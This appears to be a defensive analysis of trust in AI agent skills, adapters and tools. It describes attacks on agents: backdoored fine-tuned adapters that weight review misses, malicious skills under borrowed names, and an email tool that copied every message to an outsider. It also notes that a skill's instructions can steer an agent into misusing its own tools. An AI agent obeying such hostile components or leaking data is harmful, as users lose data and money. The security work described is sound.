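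Tests that use the weights can be more accurate. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues calculated how likely two models' weights would be to look so similar if each model had been trained from its own random starting weights. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. Their method still worked after extensive fine-tuning of one of the models.

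For some networks, the trainer could prove authorship. Bogdanov and colleagues show that their backdoor can serve as a secret mark. The trainer reveals a special input, and anyone can verify it by running the model twice. This requires the unusual random first layer described above, so it doesn't help with today's language models.

These tests can expose a false claim about the base model, but they can't show that a fine-tune is safe, because a backdoored fine-tune of Llama is still a descendant of Llama. They would be most useful after someone discovered a problem in a base model, because a hub could then search for descendants that don't declare that model as their base.

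### What origin adds for weights

A reader can often find the harmful part of a skill, so the agent doesn't have to rely on the publisher alone. Suppose 2% of a source's components are malicious. If a review that catches 90% of malicious skills finds nothing wrong, the risk falls to about 0.2%. Bulut's weight review caught none of the backdoored adapters, so after a clean result the risk would still be 2%. When inspection fails like this, the agent has to judge the risk almost entirely by the source.

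Good information about origin can also make testing more effective. Bulut's methods need a trusted copy of the base model and a short description of what the fine-tune is supposed to change. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 models when the description didn't allow the redirected web requests, but only 1 of the same 47 when it did. A user who doesn't know an adapter's purpose can't tell whether an odd change is an attack or a feature.

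A publisher could help users by stating the exact base model, the training data, any model that generated the data, and the intended changes. A newcomer can provide all this as easily as a famous laboratory, and others can check the base model and try to reproduce the results. But a dishonest publisher could leave poisoned examples out of the published data, and a user would have trouble proving it. The agent therefore has to rely on the publisher's honesty about the training data, which it rarely has to do for the contents of a skill it can read.

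## What should an agent trust by default?

An agent has to decide what permissions to give a component, even one it can't inspect. Trust on first use, central authorities and webs of trust can each inform that decision, but all three have weaknesses.

| What goes wrong | Trust on first use | Central authority | Web of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad first contact | boltdb-go/bolt, malicious from its first stored copy | A valid certificate for a second Stripe, Inc. | PyPI's PGP keys, most of them impossible to check |
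| Stolen account or key | GitHub's leaked SSH key, whose misuse would have raised no warning | Realtek's key, which signed Stuxnet's drivers | Neglected Debian keys that a thief could have used |
| Corrupt or careless authority | No authority, though GitHub's recovery relied on one | DigiNotar, Symantec and eMudhra | Papers from an invented country at a Debian conference |
| False identities | 85 malicious skills under borrowed brand names | VeriSign's certificates for a fake Microsoft employee | Fake accounts that helped Jia Tan at XZ Utils |
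| Honest publisher's mistake | Smashing Magazine's lockout | XcodeGhost in approved iPhone apps | 252 Debian developers with outdated keys |
| Later change | postmark-mcp's update from its usual account | Urban VPN Proxy's update, under a Featured badge | The XZ Utils back door, after two years of useful work |

Some of these cases fit loosely. XZ Utils, for example, had no formal web of trust.

Combining schemes helps protect against impostors and careless authorities. A certificate gives some protection at first contact, and a remembered key can expose an authority's later mistake, as Chrome's stored Google keys did with DigiNotar. But in the last two rows the publisher was who it appeared to be, so better identification would not have helped, and a default also has to limit the harm that a correctly identified publisher can do.

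### Four possible defaults

The strictest default is to accept components only from approved sources. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. According to TechInformed, it recommends trusted registries for outside components and lists of approved tools. Under the scheme in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the agent program would refuse any skill without a valid signature from a signer the operator trusts.

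An allowlist of vetted publishers keeps out mass uploads like ClawHavoc without anyone needing to recognize the malware, and a company that needs 30 skills can feasibly vet their publishers. But it also shuts out every honest author who isn't on the list. And unless the list pins exact versions, a skill stays approved even after someone changes it, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out.

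A second option is to admit anything but confine it. *SkillGuard* (2026) does this with a permission-based framework. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub, recommends permission manifests, narrower access to secrets and confirmation of individual actions. Confinement lets newcomers in and limits the damage from a hostile author, a thief or an honest mistake.

However, components can do harm within their permissions. An email tool needs permission to send email, and postmark-mcp used it to copy every message to an outsider. Confining a skill's scripts isn't enough either, because the agent uses its own tools to follow the skill's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, warns that unless an agent's reasoning is separate from its actions, letting it read a skill can amount to letting the skill call tools. The limits therefore have to cover the whole session.

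*SoK* proposes giving a skill more permissions as evidence builds that it can be trusted. An untrusted skill starts in the lowest of four tiers, where the agent sees only its name and description. In the next tier, the agent reads its instructions. Moving up requires an explicit decision and verified provenance, and a skill that behaves reliably over many uses can reach the top tier. A single safety violation moves it down. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar advice about agents, which should gain autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

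This lets honest newcomers earn trust, but attackers can earn it too, as XZ Utils showed, and they are demoted only after a violation. Current practice also falls short because, according to *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), agent programs that consider a skill's provenance at all use it "to grant rather than deny."

The remaining option is to ignore origin and judge behavior. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) comes close to this by advising users to read any third-party skill in full, including its scripts and linked pages, and to check each part against the skill's stated purpose. Users who follow this advice treat unknown and famous authors alike, and examine what the agent will load.

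Checking only a component's contents is unlikely to reveal an attack in which the main problem is where the component comes from. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, reports that SkillFortify, a program that analyzes skills without running them, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones. But it did worse on attacks that relied on a false origin, catching only four of the eight skills with lookalike names and none of the eight that exploited a clash between package names. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence about real skills, which often do things that look risky, because Bhardwaj generated the benign skills to contain nothing malicious. Nobody can read an adapter's weights, so ignoring its origin would mean relying entirely on tests that often miss backdoors.

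### Why newcomers start distrusted

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) shows why trusting every newcomer until they misbehave, though kinder, fails when new identities are free. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name, and in each round a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

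If nobody can change names, players can punish known cheats and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. If new names are free, a player can cheat and then return as a newcomer under another name. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after any cheating, but then one malicious player or one accidental keystroke would end all cooperation.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. Starting again under a new name is then costly, so players have a reason to protect the name they have. The average payoff per round is

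1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. The average loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom never meant to cheat.

Much like the cheat in Friedman and Resnick's model, a banned ClawHub publisher who can open another GitHub account can return under a new name. Agents could make newcomers earn trust by giving them fewer permissions at first. Friedman and Resnick found this kind of low-stakes start less efficient than letting established players gain at newcomers' expense, but an agent can't gain from newcomers in that way. Low stakes also limit the harm a hostile newcomer can do.

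Entry fees are an alternative, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will exclude some honest people with less money. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have a trusted body issue each person a single, permanent pseudonym for each community. A cryptographic technique called blind signatures would prevent the body from knowing who had which pseudonym. A skill registry could use this to let authors stay anonymous without letting them return after a ban. Someone would still need to check that the applicants were different people, and a cheat might borrow a relative's identity.

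### Android's developer verification

Google is now making it harder for Android developers to create new identities by requiring them to verify who they are and register their apps. According to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), the aim is to stop malicious actors from "hiding behind anonymity". The rule took effect on September 30, 2026 for seven app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that Google will start extending it to every country in January 2027, and over several months to apps from any source.

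According to the campaign group Keep Android Open, registration requires developers to pay a fee, accept Google's terms, and provide government identification, evidence of their signing key and a list of all their app identifiers. One of the main opponents is F-Droid, a nonprofit store for free and open-source apps. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports F-Droid's September 2025 warning that the rule could effectively shut it down. F-Droid reviews its apps to exclude advertisements and trackers, so a rule about who wrote an app could override a store that checks what the app does. F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* calls Google's verification service a trojan horse. The term is rhetoric, but it rests partly on a serious complaint that phone owners can't block or disable the service.

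Google has made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices, raised from an original limit of 20, without paying a fee or showing government identification. Users can also still install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow", which requires them to turn on a setting, authenticate, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google wants the delay to disrupt scams that pressure people into installing malicious apps. In a poll by the news site Android Authority, 82% of respondents called this approach overkill or said it made Android less open, though the enthusiasts who answer such polls aren't typical phone owners.

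According to Google, registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, so most users will notice little. The figure doesn't show how many developers lose out, because thousands of small apps could together make up less than 1% of installs. The rule burdens honest hobbyists in order to make it harder for banned attackers to return, much as Friedman and Resnick's model predicts. It has been in force for only two months, in four countries, so it is too early to know how much malware it prevents.

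The delay suggests a precaution for agents. A hostile skill can pressure an agent much as a scammer pressures a phone's owner, so the agent shouldn't be able to change the setting that allows unapproved components.

### Two skills from one unknown publisher

A simple calculation shows when permissions matter more than origin. Suppose an unknown publisher offers a skill for formatting text and another for making payments. Assume each has a 2% chance of being malicious, close to the share that *ClawdPwned* judged likely malicious on ClawHub (49 of 2,556), and that a malicious skill always does as much damage as it can. Then

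expected loss = chance that the skill is malicious × damage if it is.

The damage figures below are invented. The formatting skill can spoil a document even without network access, and with access it can leak confidential ones. The payment skill can put a wrong account number into a draft payment, or drain an account if it has network access. For comparison, the last column assumes an established publisher with a 0.1% risk.

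| Skill and access | Damage if malicious | Expected loss, unknown publisher | Expected loss, established publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, no network | $50 | $1 | $0.05 |
| Formatting, network | $2,000 | $40 | $2 |
| Payment, no network | $500 | $10 | $0.50 |
| Payment, network | $10,000 | $200 | $10 |

Cutting off network access reduces the formatting skill's expected loss 40-fold, while switching to the established publisher reduces it 20-fold. So the stranger's skill without network access has a lower expected loss than the established publisher's skill with it. Formatting text doesn't require a network, so the restriction doesn't make the skill less useful.

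The payment skill needs network access to complete a payment. Suppose it saves the user $30 worth of work, and the expected loss is $200 with the unknown publisher but $10 with the established one. Then only the established publisher's skill is worth using. So origin matters most for risky permissions that the task needs.

Even then, narrowing a skill's permissions may reduce the expected loss more than choosing a better publisher. If the agent program withheld the card number from the stranger's payment skill and capped total payments at $100, the expected loss would be about $2. *ClawdPwned* identified a skill, buy-anything, that collected users' full card details and made purchases on its own.

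Other assumptions could reverse the comparison. If the documents were already public, network access would add little risk to the formatting skill, and the publisher would matter more. Expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case is, and someone who can't afford to lose $10,000 may reasonably refuse a small chance of it. The "no network" rule has to cover the agent's other tools too, or the skill could have the agent email the documents.

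### How well the practical controls work

Waiting before installing new versions takes little effort. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined which projects do it. Dependabot is GitHub's tool for updating the software a project depends on, and since July 2025 it has let projects delay updating to new releases. Among 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, 135 adopted a delay within ten months. Of those that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days (counting each package ecosystem in a project separately). The researchers could identify a motive in 92 cases, and 83 of those involved security.

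The study didn't measure whether the delays stopped any attacks. A week's wait would have avoided the TanStack malware, but not the cloned Paperclip skills, which stayed up longer. Waiting probably helps less with skills than with ordinary packages, because more researchers watch the package registries.

A delay also has to be configured correctly to work. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project that had written "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4", because Dependabot ignored the setting and didn't delay any updates. Agents should be able to install urgent security fixes early, but only after confirming from a source other than the update itself that they are security fixes, since an attacker can call any update a security fix.

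Permission lists work only if the agent program enforces them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes blocking any tool call that needs a capability the skill didn't declare. Few authors declare their skills' tools, so applying this rule strictly would stop most existing skills from using any. An agent program could instead set the limits from the user's task and withhold the command line until a skill needs it. Pandey and colleagues saw only a small share of skills use a command line in their sandbox, so this might interrupt few sessions.

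ASD (2026) likewise recommends giving agents only the permissions their tasks require, and GovTech Review's summary of ASD's advice also includes isolating them. Advice to isolate agents is easier to find than measurements of how much isolation helps, but the reasoning is strong, because a program with no route to the internet can't send files there, whatever instructions a skill contains. The protection weakens each time someone opens a route for convenience.

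Companies can combine several controls in an allowlist. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends keeping approved skills in a company repository, pinning each to a hash, and giving each a named owner and a reviewer who isn't its author. Trent also recommends removing unused skills every quarter and having the agent program refuse anything not on the list. This advice is practical, but Trent's estimate that most teams get 80% of the value from the simplest version isn't based on a measurement. An allowlist can't control agents that a company doesn't know about. TechInformed describes a survey, commissioned by the security vendor Token Security, in which 82% of companies had unknown AI agents on their systems.

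SkillFortify also gives each skill a trust score, which combines four signals that each run from 0 to 1:

T = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H.

P measures the publisher's verified identity and signature, B the result of the program's analysis, C community use and H the skill's security record. A skill is labeled "signed" if it scores at least 0.25, "community verified" at 0.5 and "formally verified" at 0.75. The program then multiplies a skill's score by the lowest score among the skills it depends on.

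Averaging the signals has odd results. Suppose an attacker takes over a popular publisher's account and releases a skill in which the analysis finds a critical violation. If the skill gets full marks on every other signal, it scores 0.7 and counts as community verified. A new, anonymous skill with no users gets the same label, with a score of exactly 0.5, if the analysis finds nothing and an empty record counts as clean.

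Scores also halve about every 69 days without an update. A skill that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.14 after 180 days, which puts it in the "unsigned" category even if its signature is still valid. Publishing an update removes this penalty, although updates are a common way for attackers to introduce malware. Bhardwaj tested the scores on ten constructed scenarios and confirmed that the scores follow the formula, but the test did not show that skills with low scores do more harm. An agent would be safer if it blocked any skill with a critical finding, whatever the skill's other scores, and used origin only to choose among skills that pass.

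### Who decides, and what to do when nobody is there

No single party knows enough to make all these decisions. A registry can check publishers' names and withdraw a bad skill for everyone, but it can't see what data a particular agent holds. The agent's maker can build in safeguards, such as checking pinned hashes and blocking network access. An employer knows which data and accounts are at risk and usually bears the loss, so it should set the approved sources and spending limits on work machines. Users know the task best, but they stop reading approval prompts that appear too often.

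People who run agents on their own computers should be able to override the maker's defaults, as Android owners can, through a slow procedure outside the agent. An agent should be able to give a component fewer permissions than the agent's owner allows, but never more.

To apply different limits to different skills, the agent program must track which skill led to an action. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* proposes that a skill's content may lead to the use of the agent's powers only if someone has validated the content for that operation, the user has consented to that kind of use, or the program making the final check can still identify the content's origin. The last condition helps only if the program uses that information, for example by letting a stranger's skill edit a document but not send it.

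Agents often work overnight or in the background, when nobody can answer a question. ASD recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes blocking any irreversible call that lacks an explicit, recorded decision. The agent should not treat silence as approval. It can still try a new skill on a copy of the files without network access, or prepare a payment without sending it. If a component changes, the agent can keep using the old version or work without the component, and leave a note for the user.

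This will leave some work unfinished until morning. An employer can reduce the delay by deciding some things in advance, such as allowing payments of up to $100 to existing suppliers. If the agent can't confirm an urgent security fix, it can switch off the affected component until someone responds, since switching it back on is easy.
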